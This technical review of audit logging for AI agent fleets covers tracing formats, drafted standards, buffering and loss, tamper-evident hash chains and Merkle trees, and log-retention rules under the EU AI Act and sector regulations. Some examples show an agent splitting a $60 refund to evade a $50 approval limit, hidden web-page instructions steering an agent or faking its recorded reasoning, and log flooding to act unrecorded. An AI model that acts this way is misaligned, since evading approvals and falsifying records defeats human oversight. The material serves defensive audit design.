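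Siddharth, Garai and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability*, describe an IBM system with this weakness. Its six agents fetch and chart monitoring data. At start-up, five of them load tracing software that writes each agent's model and tool calls to that agent's own log. To follow a request from one agent to another, an engineer has to join their logs. Siddharth and colleagues note that this would be unnecessary if the agents passed the trace context (in essence, the trace ID and the parent's span ID) in the messages they already exchange.

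Even complete parent IDs record only who gave a task to whom. Surapani and colleagues distinguish this chain of authority from the path that information takes into a prompt. In Shah and Kathrotia's example, the agent's task did not come from the manipulated product page, so no parent ID leads to it. Investigators can trace an action back to such a page only if the log also identifies the documents, messages and memory entries that were in the agent's prompt.

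### Shared formats in late 2026

Logs from different products are much easier to join if they use the same field names, but the field names in OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are still changing. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, version 1.37 replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, version 1.39 added conventions for MCP, and version 1.41 changed the naming of tool spans. OpenTelemetry moved the conventions to a separate repository in June 2026. According to Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026), the conventions still had "Development" status and no official release on August 21. OpenTelemetry's engineers were still writing tracing code to follow them in November.

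OpenTelemetry tells developers whose tracing code follows version 1.36 or earlier of its conventions to keep producing the old names by default and to offer the new ones as an option. This keeps existing dashboards working, but one company's logs can contain both sets of names. An investigator who searches only for the new name would then miss, without any error message, records from agents that still use the old one. Operators can guard against this by storing the version of the conventions with each record and translating old names as records arrive.

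The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) gives security products a common format for events such as logins, process starts and API calls (requests from one program to another), so that an investigator can match an agent's actions with records from firewalls and login systems. OCSF has had stable releases since version 1.0 in 2023. It is unclear how well its late-2026 release covers agents, so before adopting it an operator should check that it has fields for the model, the delegation and the permission decision. Elastic uses its own similar format, the Elastic Common Schema, to match hook records with its other security data.

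ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard in preparation, covers what a logging system must be able to do and leaves the choice of fields largely open. The draft, listed by the European standards body CEN as *Artificial intelligence* (2025), requires logs to link related events where managing risk calls for it and it is technically feasible. It also requires documentation that justifies the choice of events and the precision of timestamps, and specifies how the system handles failures such as a full log memory. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, the information to log consists largely of error codes, failed operations, retries and recovery steps, along with timestamps and component and user IDs. This emphasis on errors suits software that fails with an error but fits agents poorly, because they often do the wrong thing while every call succeeds.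 An operator could probably also meet the standard without recording a full delegation chain.

Voting on that draft ended in February 2026. Adam Leon Smith reports in *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) that the standard had reached its final draft by June 5. The German standards body, DIN, still lists a final draft on its project page, *Artificial intelligence* (2026). CEN plans to publish the European edition in June 2027.

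A companion European standard, prEN 18229-1, is meant to help companies meet the logging requirements of the EU's AI Act. The draft text in CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* went out for comment in May 2026, and publication is planned for May 2027. It defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how a system was functioning, in enough detail to verify that it stayed within its intended purpose. It also counts an expected change that doesn't occur as an event, which is useful for agents because a missing approval can matter more than anything the agent did.

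### Recorded reasoning as evidence

Many models write out reasoning before they answer or request a tool, and an operator who can obtain this text has to decide whether to keep it. Version 1.41 of the OpenTelemetry conventions added a count of reasoning tokens, according to Greptime. This count measures how much a model reasoned but doesn't record the content.

Suppose the payments agent, which may refund up to $50 without approval, refunds the $60 kettle in two payments of $30. The metadata shows two permitted refunds. The split looks innocent if the agent's recorded reasoning is that the kettle and its base were both damaged and the shop lists them separately. If the reasoning is that two smaller payments avoid the approval step, the shop has a serious problem. Reasoning text also dates from before the action, unlike an explanation requested afterwards. It can also refer to the message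 or document the agent was following, which an investigator can then check.

However, a model generates its reasoning in the same way as the rest of its output, and the text may not include everything that influenced the action. Hidden instructions on a web page could change an agent's actions without appearing in its reasoning, or could tell it to record a false reason. Some providers return only a summary of the reasoning, or none, so the log may not contain the original text. Elastic argues that incident responders ultimately need a record of actions. That is true for many questions. For example, an auditor who checks whether refunds above $50 had approval doesn't need a motive. The argument is weaker for the two $30 payments, where the motive distinguishes a normal refund from an evasion of the rules.

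An agent's recorded reasoning is much more informative about its motive when it is incriminating than when it is innocent. Suppose an agent split a refund in two. If it did so to avoid needing approval, it could have recorded that motive or claimed that it was refunding two damaged parts. An agent that really was refunding two damaged parts would be unlikely to write about avoiding approval.

An investigator who has the full prompt can test the explanation by rerunning the step many times, with and without the suspected cause. If the agent splits the refund in 18 of 20 runs when the prompt includes the $50 limit, and in 1 of 20 when it doesn't, the limit probably influenced the decision, regardless of the reasoning the agent gave. The test requires stored content as well as metadata. It also requires the same model version, which the provider may have withdrawn before the investigation.

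## Writing logs at high rates without losing or altering records

The capture point first writes each event to a local buffer, which is memory or a file on the agent's machine. A collector, a program on or near that machine, reads the buffer and sends the events in batches to a durable queue. The queue keeps them on disk, normally with copies on several machines, until the store can accept them. The store then writes them in searchable form.

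### Drops, duplicates and disorder

A buffer in memory loses its contents in a crash, and any buffer loses events once it is full. *Ellipsis* (2022) describes buffer overflow in Linux Audit, the standard Linux tool for recording system calls (requests from programs to the operating system). Linux Audit puts a record of each call in a buffer and lets the program continue while background programs write the records to disk. When records arrive faster than the background programs can write them, the buffer overflows and loses records.

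Sequence numbers reveal such losses. If the capture point numbers each agent's events and the store holds 4,411 and 4,413 but not 4,412, an event is missing. The capture point must number events before they enter the buffer, because a collector that numbers only what it receives will produce a sequence with no gaps even when events have been lost. Events missing from the end of a sequence also leave no gap, so the agent's software can send its latest number every minute, even when the agent is idle, to reveal those losses.

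Acknowledgements prevent most losses in transit. The collector keeps each batch until the queue confirms that it is on disk, and sends the batch again if no confirmation comes. This can create duplicates. If the queue saved the batch but the confirmation got lost, the batch arrives twice, and an investigator might count two refunds where there was one. To prevent this, the capture point usually gives each event a unique ID, and the store discards any event whose ID it already has. Keeping one hour of 16-byte IDs for the reference fleet takes about 576 MB. A store that checks only the last hour will still accept duplicates from a laptop that reconnects after a weekend offline.

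Recognising duplicates by their content is riskier. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes Sello, a protocol in which the service an agent calls signs a receipt for the call. Sello treats two receipts as one event if they share the signing key, access token, action type, input hash and output hash, and their timestamps fall in the same second. This removes some replayed receipts, but it also counts two real calls as one if an agent makes the same call twice in the same second and gets the same reply.

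Events also arrive out of order, because collectors work in parallel and resend some batches. Timestamps only partly restore the order, since clocks on different machines disagree slightly. Sequence numbers give the order within one agent, and parent IDs show which agent's event led to another's. Bindschaedler and colleagues pass all events through a single writer, which puts them in one order, and tag events that ran in parallel so that readers don't infer causation from the order of arrival. Uncoordinated writers can also lose records. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, found that an agent ledger silently lost 9.66% of its records with two concurrent writers and 31.32% with eight.

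### A ten-minute burst

Suppose a shared tool fails and the reference fleet's agents all start retrying. For ten minutes, events arrive at 30,000 per second instead of 10,000, and the store accepts 15,000. The queue absorbs the difference:

(30,000 − 15,000) events per second × 600 seconds = 9 million events, or about 9 GB

When arrivals return to 10,000 per second, the store has spare capacity of 5,000 per second, so it clears the backlog in 30 minutes.

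Nine gigabytes is a small amount of disk space, and no events are lost. But an event that arrives at the end of the burst isn't searchable for ten minutes, and searches of recent events stay incomplete for 40 minutes in all.

Recovery time depends heavily on spare capacity. If the store accepts 11,000 events per second, the backlog would reach 11.4 million events and take more than three hours to clear. A store sized for exactly the average rate would never clear the backlog.

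Whether events are lost depends on the size of the queue. A queue limited to 5 GB would fill after about five and a half minutes and then lose half of the arriving events, a total of 4 million by the end of the burst. One event in five is a model call, so if each of those carried its 400 KB context, the backlog of 9 million events would take up about 720 GB.

If the queue itself is unreachable, the agents' machines have to store the events. With 10,000 agents, ten minutes of the burst is only 1.8 MB per agent, so a buffer on disk can cover a long outage. Until the events are sent, though, they remain on the machine where an agent or an intruder is most likely to be able to change them.

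### When the buffer is full

Sooner or later some outage will outlast the buffer, and the operator has to have decided whether agents then continue unlogged or stop.

Vault stores passwords and keys for other software. According to HashiCorp's *Audit devices*, it sends a record of each request to one or more audit devices, such as a file, and doesn't respond to a request that none of them can record. A few paths, including health checks, are exempt. HashiCorp's reason is that ignoring audit failures "opens an avenue for attack". If a logging system drops records when its buffer is full, an intruder who controls one agent could have it fill the buffer with junk events and then do damage unrecorded.

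Letting agents continue when logging fails prevents a logging fault from stopping the whole business. HashiCorp's *Recover blocked audit devices* warns that Vault can stop responding when a network outage blocks its audit logging. A second audit device helps if one returns an error, because Vault continues as long as another can record the request, but if one device hangs, all requests wait for it. A strict rule also gives the intruder with the junk events a way to shut down the fleet. Stopping an agent partway through a task can also do harm, for example if it has cancelled a patient's appointment but not yet booked the new one. Elastic's collector, which never holds up a developer's agent, is a reasonable choice where the main risk is that people uninstall it.

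A single logging rule for all actions seems unnecessary. For a refund, the software can record the permission decision, wait for the queue to confirm it, make the payment and then record the result. The wait should add milliseconds to a step that takes seconds. If logging fails after the payment, the log contains an approved refund with no result, and an investigator knows to check with the payment service. Agents that only read public web pages can continue while their log buffer overflows, if the software counts the records it drops. The hard part is sorting actions in advance, because a shell command can be harmless or disastrous.

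### Losses measured under overload

Operating-system recorders can lose most of their log data under heavy load. In *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025) ran seven stress tests, including a simulated mail server and a build of the Linux kernel, on virtual machines with 36 processor cores. QuickLog2, a tamper-evident recorder built on Linux Audit, lost between 31% and 98% of its log data. eAudit, a faster recorder without tamper evidence, lost at most 5%, but its losses rose to between 10% and 52% when the researchers added cryptographic protection.

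Their own system, Nitro, has the same protection and lost at most 2.2%. Each core signs its own records, so the cores don't wait for each other, and the recorder moves data in fewer, larger transfers. Each core's 32 KB buffer empties into a shared 64 MB buffer every 200 milliseconds, and the shared buffer empties once a second. They chose these values after simulating 1,764 combinations. More frequent transfers reduced losses but used more processor time, and infrequent transfers risked overflowing a buffer.

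A program that deliberately floods the recorder causes even greater losses. In the tests of *Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation* (2023), the recorder Sysdig lost about a third of events on single-core machines and almost 99% on 32-core machines, presumably because more cores can produce events faster. The recorder LTTng lost none on one core and 60–72% on 32. Linux Audit lost nearly everything once the flood reached 1% of its maximum rate. The paper's own system, NoDrop, lost nothing. Its approach is similar to stopping the agent, but at the operating-system level. According to Zhao and colleagues, recorders of this type make the system wait until each record is safe, which slows it down considerably.

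All these tests were designed to cause an overload. An agent in the reference fleet produces one event per second, which any recorder could handle. The losses matter to operators who also record system calls, especially while agents build software, and to anyone who expects an intruder to flood the log on purpose.

### Hash chains and Merkle trees

Even a complete log is poor evidence if someone could have edited it after it was written. Tamper-evident logs rely on hash functions, which turn data of any length into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 32-byte fingerprint, and nobody knows how to find two inputs with the same fingerprint.

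In a hash chain, each event's fingerprint also depends on the one before:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), event i)

Here H is the hash function and h(i) is the fingerprint stored with event i. If someone changes the amount in event 500 from $60 to $50, h(500) no longer matches. Correcting h(500) breaks the match at event 501, and so on to the end of the log. The prototype in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) starts its chain from a fixed word and comes with a checking program that recomputes the fingerprints and reports the first mismatch.

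A hash chain alone does not expose every change. Bindschaedler and colleagues edited and deleted events at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events, and the chain exposed the changes at nine of them. It missed changes to the last event, which has no successor. A forger can also hide a change by recomputing every later fingerprint, since this requires no secret. In *Halo-record*, Zorz (2026) describes this problem in an open-source package that keeps a hash-chained log of an agent's actions. The operator could delete a day of records and rebuild the chain, and the file would still pass the check.

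Secret keys make such forgery harder. Nitro computes a running tag from the records and a secret key, and replaces the key after every record, so an intruder who takes over the machine at 14:05 finds no key that could forge a record from 14:03. QuickLog2 keeps a single tag for a whole collection of records, so an auditor can tell that something changed but not where. An older system, KennyLoggings, stores a tag with every record, but this takes 5% more storage and 40% more running time. Nitro saves an encrypted copy of its running tag now and then, so an auditor can tell which earlier stretch of the log is intact.

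Chains are also slow to check. To prove to an outsider that one event belongs to a day's log, the reference fleet's operator might have to hand over all 864 million records. A Merkle tree avoids this. The operator hashes each event, then hashes the fingerprints in pairs, then pairs of those, until one fingerprint remains, called the root. For four events A, B, C and D:

root = H( H( H(A), H(B) ), H( H(C), H(D) ) )

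To prove that C is included, the operator supplies C, the fingerprint of D and the joint fingerprint of A and B. The outsider recomputes the root and compares it with a trusted copy. Each doubling of the log adds one fingerprint to the proof. A day's log has 864 million records, which is between 2²⁹ and 2³⁰, so a proof needs about 30 fingerprints, or 960 bytes. The proof reveals no other customer's records.

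Agent Flight Recorder, built by Bindschaedler and colleagues, combines the two methods. It chains events, builds a Merkle tree over every 100 of them, and hashes each tree's root together with the previous batch's result, so a deleted batch leaves a visible break. In their tests, the system caught every edit, deletion and reordering, including those affecting the last event. It didn't catch a fork, in which an operator shows two people different logs that are each internally consistent. Detecting a fork required a copy of the roots kept outside the operator's control.

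The median event took about 48 microseconds, which would allow one writer roughly 20,000 events per second, but this excludes the work done at the end of each batch. Building the tree took about 4 milliseconds, which lowers the sustained rate to about 11,000 per second. Preparing and signing a blockchain transaction as well brought this to about 30 milliseconds, which would lower the rate to about 2,900 if the writer waited for it. These are speeds for a Python prototype, and according to the paper, a production system would submit the transactions in the background. Even so, a fleet with bursts of 30,000 events per second can't rely on a single chain. Giving each agent its own chain and putting the chains' latest fingerprints into a shared tree solves this, but the events then have no single order.

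### Signing each event or each batch

A digital signature is made with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can use it to check who signed a record. ML-DSA-44 is a signature method designed to resist quantum computers, so it may suit logs that must stay credible for decades. In *Post-Quantum Authentication of IoT Data on Ethereum*, Sie (2026) measured 0.061 milliseconds per ML-DSA-44 signature on one processor core, compared with 0.020 milliseconds for the commonly used ECDSA method. *Evaluating Post-Quantum and Hybrid Signatures for Blockchains* (2026) reports almost the same time for ECDSA but 0.185 milliseconds for ML-DSA-44, so operators should measure ML-DSA-44 on their own machines.

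An ECDSA signature takes 64 bytes and an ML-DSA-44 signature 2,420. For the reference fleet at its average rate, this gives:

| | Every event signed | Batches of 100 signed |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures per day | 864 million | 8.64 million |
| ECDSA, processor time | 20% of one core | 0.2% |
| ECDSA, storage per day | 55 GB | 0.55 GB |
| ML-DSA-44, processor time | 61–185% of one core | 0.6–1.9% |
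| ML-DSA-44, storage per day | 2.1 TB | 21 GB |

Signing every event with ECDSA is practical, but with ML-DSA-44 the signatures would take up more than twice as much space as the 864 GB of events. Signing events in batches removes most of this storage overhead. *Post-Quantum-Resilient Audit Evidence for Long-Lived Regulated Systems* (2025) shows that N records in batches of b need N/b signatures, plus a short Merkle proof (seven hashes for a batch of 100) for each record that anyone wants to check.

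Saving each record separately limits speed far more than the cryptography does. The system in *Right to History* (2026), which stores and checkpoints every agent action individually, handles about 400 actions per second. The pipeline in *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) processes more than 130,000 log records per second into Merkle trees with under 5 MB of memory. Tessera, Google's software for public Merkle logs, falls between the two. Transparency.dev's *Tessera v1.0 is here* reports over 10,000 entries per second on an ordinary file system and 5,000 on Google's cloud, and quotes one operator who reached 18,000. In a cloud test reported in Transparency.dev's *Introducing TesseraCT*, a complete service built on Tessera for web certificates accepted 1,700 entries per second.

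None of the Tessera figures reaches the burst rate of 30,000 events per second. But if the fleet submits one root per 100 events, the burst is only 300 entries per second, which even the slowest of these systems could handle.

Batching leaves events unprotected until the batch closes. At 10,000 events per second, a shared batch of 100 events fills in 10 milliseconds. An agent with its own chain that logs one event per second takes 100 seconds to fill a batch of that size, so single-agent batches should also close after a fixed time, even if they aren't full.

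### What a valid log cannot show

All these methods protect a record from the moment the recorder processes it, but they can't show that it was true then. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the log of the coding agent aider and then made aider's own software write false logs. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs, including 14 in which the software left out a reply from the model and 14 in which it added a sentence the model never produced.

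A valid log cannot prove that every event was recorded. If an agent sends two approved emails, then sends a third without approval and never logs it, the log is identical to one from an agent that sent only the first two. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) uses this argument to prove that signatures and hash chains on an agent's own records can never establish that all its actions followed a rule. Disproving such a claim takes only one unapproved email in the mail gateway's log, provided the separate log of approvals is complete.

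*Mandato* (2026) appears to disagree. It describes a system that checks each agent action against a signed permission and chains the decisions, and it argues that an auditor can verify the log's completeness without trusting the operator. That can be true for decisions the system made and logged, but not for actions that never passed through it or decisions that the operator's software left out before chaining.

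Logs can also omit records without any bad intent. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call per reply. When the model requests several, SWE-agent rejects the reply without logging it or the rejection. Dai and colleagues found that this and one similar problem had left tool calls out of the logs of 19 of 28 runs with one model. Careful reading misses many altered logs. Of the three AI models they tested, the one best at telling altered logs from clean ones flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the clean ones, and a human panel did worse.

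A second record of the traffic between agent and model, written by something other than the agent's software, worked much better. On runs not used to develop the method, comparing this record with the agent's own log in both directions found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean logs. The model provider's stored copy of the calls matched the outside record byte for byte, so a provider's log could serve the same purpose for model calls. However, none of the 16 agent frameworks examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework.

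Logging systems built for agents differ mainly in which component writes the record. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) moves record-writing out of the agent's process and signs a receipt for each tool call. It offers no way to sign the model's own prose, so an agent's claim to have done something can't pass for a tool result.

| System | Who writes the record | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Halo-record | A package inside the agent | Hash chain, optional outside witness |
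| Agent Flight Recorder | A recorder that intercepts tool calls | Hash chain, Merkle batches, roots on a public blockchain |
| Epistemic Guard | A proxy outside the agent's process | Signed receipts in a Merkle tree |
| Mandato | The software that permits or refuses actions | Hash chain, Merkle roots with outside timestamps |
| Sello | The service that receives the call | Signed, encrypted receipts in a public Merkle log |

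Sello makes forgery hardest, because neither the agent nor its operator has the signing key. Each receipt takes the service 0.45 milliseconds of processor time and is 467 bytes long. At the reference fleet's minimum rate of 2,000 tool calls per second, receipts would use about one processor core in total across all the services and 81 GB of storage a day. But Figuera reports that no services have adopted Sello. It also can't cover commands that the agent runs on its own machine, because no outside service is involved to sign for them. The owner also depends on the public log's operator to return all receipts. A Merkle proof shows that a receipt is in the log, but an operator who returns only ten of twenty receipts can still supply a valid proof for each of the ten.

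### Write permissions, write-once storage and outside witnesses

The simplest protection is to separate permissions. The agent's credentials should allow it to add records but not to change or delete them, and the people who run the agents shouldn't administer the log store. Operators often have to arrange this themselves. Of the four open-source agents that Pirch and colleagues examined, three had no logging comparable to an operating system's, and the fourth had only partially comparable logging.

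Write-once storage extends the restriction to administrators. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails* recommends Object Lock in Compliance mode, a setting of AWS's S3 storage service. Not even the account owner can then overwrite or delete a stored file version before its retention date, so personal data logged by mistake is hard to erase. The lock applies to whole files, so the pipeline has to collect events into a file first, and the lock doesn't protect them until that file is complete. A one-minute file for the reference fleet holds 600 MB of events.

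Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain and write-once storage sufficient for a company's internal audits. A customer or a court may want evidence that doesn't depend on the operator's word, and an outside witness provides some. Zorz explains that halo-record's witness periodically stores the number of records and the latest fingerprint. If the operator later deletes a day of records and rebuilds the chain, it won't match the stored count and fingerprint. Someone other than the operator has to run the witness, because otherwise the customer or court would still be relying on the operator's word.

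Two companies that already share an auditor can use a timestamping service or a common Merkle log as the witness. In the EU, according to *Mandato*, a timestamp or seal from a qualified provider also gives the checkpoint a legal presumption of integrity. Companies that can't agree on whom to trust can publish the roots on a public blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost network, with one root per 100 events. That would be about $20,000 a day for the reference fleet. The fee depends on the number of roots, so publishing one per second would cost about $200 a day and one per minute about $3.30. At one per minute, an intruder could rewrite up to 600,000 recent events without contradicting any published root.

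## How long laws and sector rules require logs to be kept

How long AI agent logs must be kept depends on what the agent does, where it does it and what kind of record it creates. No law sets a single period for all of them. The EU's AI Act comes closest to a general rule, but its logging duties cover only systems it classes as high-risk and don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Most other periods come from rules on trading, payments, health care and hiring, which apply whether a person or an agent does the work.

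### Six months for logs, ten years for documents

The AI Act gives separate duties to providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. A company that builds an agent for its own use can be both.

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying when a system may become dangerous or has changed substantially, to the provider's monitoring after release, and to the deployer's monitoring of its operation. The article lists required fields only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. These fields are the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match,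 and the people who verified the result.

For other systems, the level of traceability has to be "appropriate to the intended purpose". The article sets no event rate, no limit on lost events and no search speed. It also doesn't specify whether a log needs prompts and replies or only metadata. Two examples from the data protection blog datenschutz notizen suggest deciding by what the logs need to show. Logs could show that a hiring system has begun to reject applicants from one region, or that a bank's reviewers approve every credit recommendation without assessing it. Detecting the first requires a log that links each rejection to the applicant's region, and detecting the second requires the reviewer's name and the time of each approval. Metadata could cover both if the log was designed to include those fields.

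Article 19, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep automatically generated logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. The sixth paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 26* places the same duty on deployers. For the reference fleet, six months of metadata comes to about 158 TB. Storing each new piece of text once would add about 250 TB, and storing every full context would add 12,600 TB.

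Both duties cover only logs under the company's control, which is awkward for agents because different companies may hold parts of the record. If a bank uses a vendor-hosted agent, the vendor may hold the prompts and model calls while the bank holds the gateway's log and its own database records. It is also unclear whether the gateway's log counts as one that the AI system generated. A cautious deployer would keep the gateway's log for six months anyway and put the vendor's retention period into the contract.

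The duty to keep logs applies to logs the system generated, so it could be read as letting an operator who samples traces, discarding 99 in 100 before writing them, keep only the remainder. Relying on this reading is risky, because deployers must also follow the provider's instructions for use, and datenschutz notizen notes that providers have to describe how to collect and store the logs properly.

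Banks and other financial institutions subject to EU internal governance rules keep these logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires. The AI Act sets no separate retention period for them, so each institution has to work out which class of financial record its agent logs belong to.

The ten-year period sometimes mentioned in discussions of AI logs applies to documents about the system, not to its logs. Under *Article 18*, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, a provider must keep five kinds of documents available to authorities until ten years after the system went on the market or into service. They are the technical documentation, the quality management documentation, any changes that outside assessors approved, any decisions those assessors issued, and the declaration that the system conforms to EU law. For most agents these documents would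 fit on a memory stick, while ten years of the reference fleet's metadata would take up more than three petabytes.

An authority can also extend a retention period by order. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, lets the Commission's AI Office require a company to keep all data and documents needed to assess its compliance. This power mainly covers AI systems built on a general-purpose model that the provider or another company in its group developed, so it would usually apply to an agent sold by the company that trained its model. It also covers AI built into very large online platforms and search engines.

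The AI Office has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine. A company that deletes its logs after six months could therefore have to defend itself over events for which it has no records. This is a reason to keep selected evidence, such as approvals and the actions they authorised, for longer than the minimum, but the company needs its own justification for keeping any personal data in that evidence.

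### When the EU duties start

The amended Act has two start dates for the logging and retention duties:

- **2 December 2027** for systems with a use listed in Annex III, such as hiring or consumer credit. The original date was 2 August 2026.
- **2 August 2028** for systems that fall under the product safety laws in Annex I, such as those on medical devices. The original date was 2 August 2027.

The EU postponed the dates because technical standards and national supervision were late. The draft logging standards described earlier are due only months before the first deadline.

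Some agents will be exempt from the duties for longer, because the Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) paraphrases this as a "substantial modification". The Act defines that term as a change that the provider did not plan for in the system's initial conformity assessment (the check that it meets the Act's requirements) and that affects its compliance or alters its intended purpose. This definition is hard to apply to a system from before the deadline, which may never have had such an assessment. An agent might get a new model every few months and a new tool every week, and it isn't obvious which of these changes would end its exemption. An operator who relies on the exemption should at least record each change and its date.

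For high-risk systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030 in any case.

Products under Annex I have further exceptions. According to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Commission can limit the duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where product law already gives equal protection. Those duties include logging capability and the provider's six-month log retention, but not the deployer's six-month retention in Article 26. Machinery is no longer under the full high-risk regime. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the Commission must instead write the logging requirements, including the provider's retention duty, into the machinery rules. A company whose agents control factory robots will therefore have to follow those rules as well.

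### When an agent counts as high-risk

Whether an agent is high-risk depends on its intended purpose. The shop's refund agent is outside Annex III, so the Act doesn't require the shop to keep the agent's logs for six months. The same software would be high-risk if its provider intended it to select job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness.

The most detailed guidance on this question is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026). The guidelines aren't binding, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow them. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

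In the draft, the European Commission treats several AI systems that together influence a decision about a person as one system, and it explicitly includes agents that work through linked actions. A provider can't avoid the high-risk class by having one agent summarise applications, another score them and a third write the rejection letters. The six-month retention period also applies to the logs of all three agents.

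Human approval doesn't change the class either. If a recruiter confirms every rejection, the agent still has a listed purpose. Approval matters only as evidence for an exemption, for example that the agent performs a narrow procedural or preparatory task. An agent that renames application files could qualify for that exemption, but not if it also profiles applicants.

Providers of general-purpose agents have more reason to worry, because the draft treats high-risk uses as intended if a provider presents an agent as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude those uses. Excluding hiring in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising shows the agent ranking applicants. If the provider did exclude high-risk uses and a customer adapts the agent to hiring anyway, the customer can become the provider and take on the provider's duties on logs and documents.

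Small differences in purpose can decide whether an agent is high-risk. An agent that assesses only companies' credit is not high-risk, even if it also considers an owner who backs the company's loan. The credit category excludes agents used to detect financial fraud, but the Irish law firm William Fry points out that the life and health insurance category has no equivalent exception. An agent that sets premiums for these policies stays high-risk even if it also looks for fraud.

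The amended Act sets no separate retention period for AI agents. It uses the term "Agentic AI" once in its new Annex XIV, which lists the types of system that outside assessors can seek approval to assess.

### Rules that follow the activity

Apart from the AI Act, the rules that apply to an agent's logs depend on what the agent does. An agent that trades securities is subject to Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) if it works for a broker-dealer, or to MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, if it works for a European investment firm. PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, covers systems that handle card data, and HIPAA protects patient information in US health care. California has regulations on automated decisions in employment. China's Cybersecurity Law and the 2022 directions of India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, set retention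 periods for system logs in general.

| Rule | Records covered | Minimum period | Duty of ready access |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | Automatic logs of high-risk systems | 6 months | Authorities can request the logs; no search speed |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Trades, ledgers and customer accounts | 6 years | "Easily accessible" for the first 2 years |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Order tickets and business communications | 3 years | "Easily accessible" for the first 2 years |
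| MiFID II | Client orders, transactions and related communications | 5 years, or up to 7 at a regulator's request | Regulators must have ready access and be able to reconstruct each key stage of a transaction |
| PCI DSS 4.0.1 | Audit logs of systems in scope | 12 months | Latest 3 months immediately available |
| HIPAA Security Rule | Required security documentation; logs disputed | 6 years | No search speed for logs |
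| California employment regulations | Applications, selection criteria and automated-decision data | 4 years | No search speed |
| China's Cybersecurity Law | Network logs | 6 months | No search speed |
| India's CERT-In directions | Logs of all information and communication systems | 180 days, rolling | Logs go to CERT-In with an incident report or on its order |

Required retention periods range from six months to seven years, mainly because the rules cover different kinds of records. Laws on system logs tend to require keeping them for months, which is long enough to investigate many intrusions. Rules on business records require keeping them for years, because disputes over a trade or a hiring decision can start long after the event. US federal agencies follow a separate logging memorandum, M-21-31.

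Under the SEC rule, one agent run can fall under several retention periods. The text in eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, requires specified classes of record to be kept for six years. According to FINRA's *Books and Records Requirements Checklist for Broker Dealers* (2022), the contents of these records include the price, date and counterparty of each trade, the firm's ledgers, and all debits and credits in customers' accounts. Order tickets and communications must be kept for three years, according to *Books and Records Retention* by the exam preparation site CertFuel.

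Suppose a broker's agent reads a client's email, checks the market four times, places an order and confirms the trade. The broker must keep the email, order and confirmation for three years, and the record of the resulting trade for six. The market checks have no obvious retention period. It is also unsettled whether a prompt that one agent sends to another is a business communication. The rule covers internal memoranda and messages about the firm's business, so a broker that deletes such prompts after 30 days is taking a legal risk.

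Since 2023, the SEC has let brokers use a storage system with a full audit trail of changes and deletions instead of write-once storage. The audit trail must allow the firm to recreate the original record.

MiFID II has stricter content requirements, though its retention period is shorter than the SEC's longest. A regulator must be able to reconstruct each key stage of processing a transaction. An agent trace with missing parent IDs could fail this requirement even if the firm had kept every event for five years.

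PCI DSS is a contractual standard, enforced mainly through card companies and banks. It comes closest to setting a rule on search speed, because it requires the most recent three months of logs to be immediately available for analysis. If the whole reference fleet were in scope, three months of metadata would take up about 78 TB of hot storage, and the other nine months, about 237 TB, could be in cold storage. An operator can greatly reduce these volumes by keeping card data away from most agents. The refund agent needs only an order number, although its ability to trigger payments may still bring it into scope.

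The same standard also limits what the log may contain. Merchants may not store a card's security code after the payment is authorised, even if it is encrypted. If a customer types the code into a chat with the agent, an operator who keeps the full transcript for 12 months to comply with the logging rule will break the rule on security codes.

#### Do HIPAA's six years cover logs?

HIPAA's Security Rule requires health care organisations to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic patient information. A separate provision requires them to keep written security policies, and records of any "action, activity, or assessment" that the rule says must be documented, for six years. The rule does not set a retention period specifically for audit logs.

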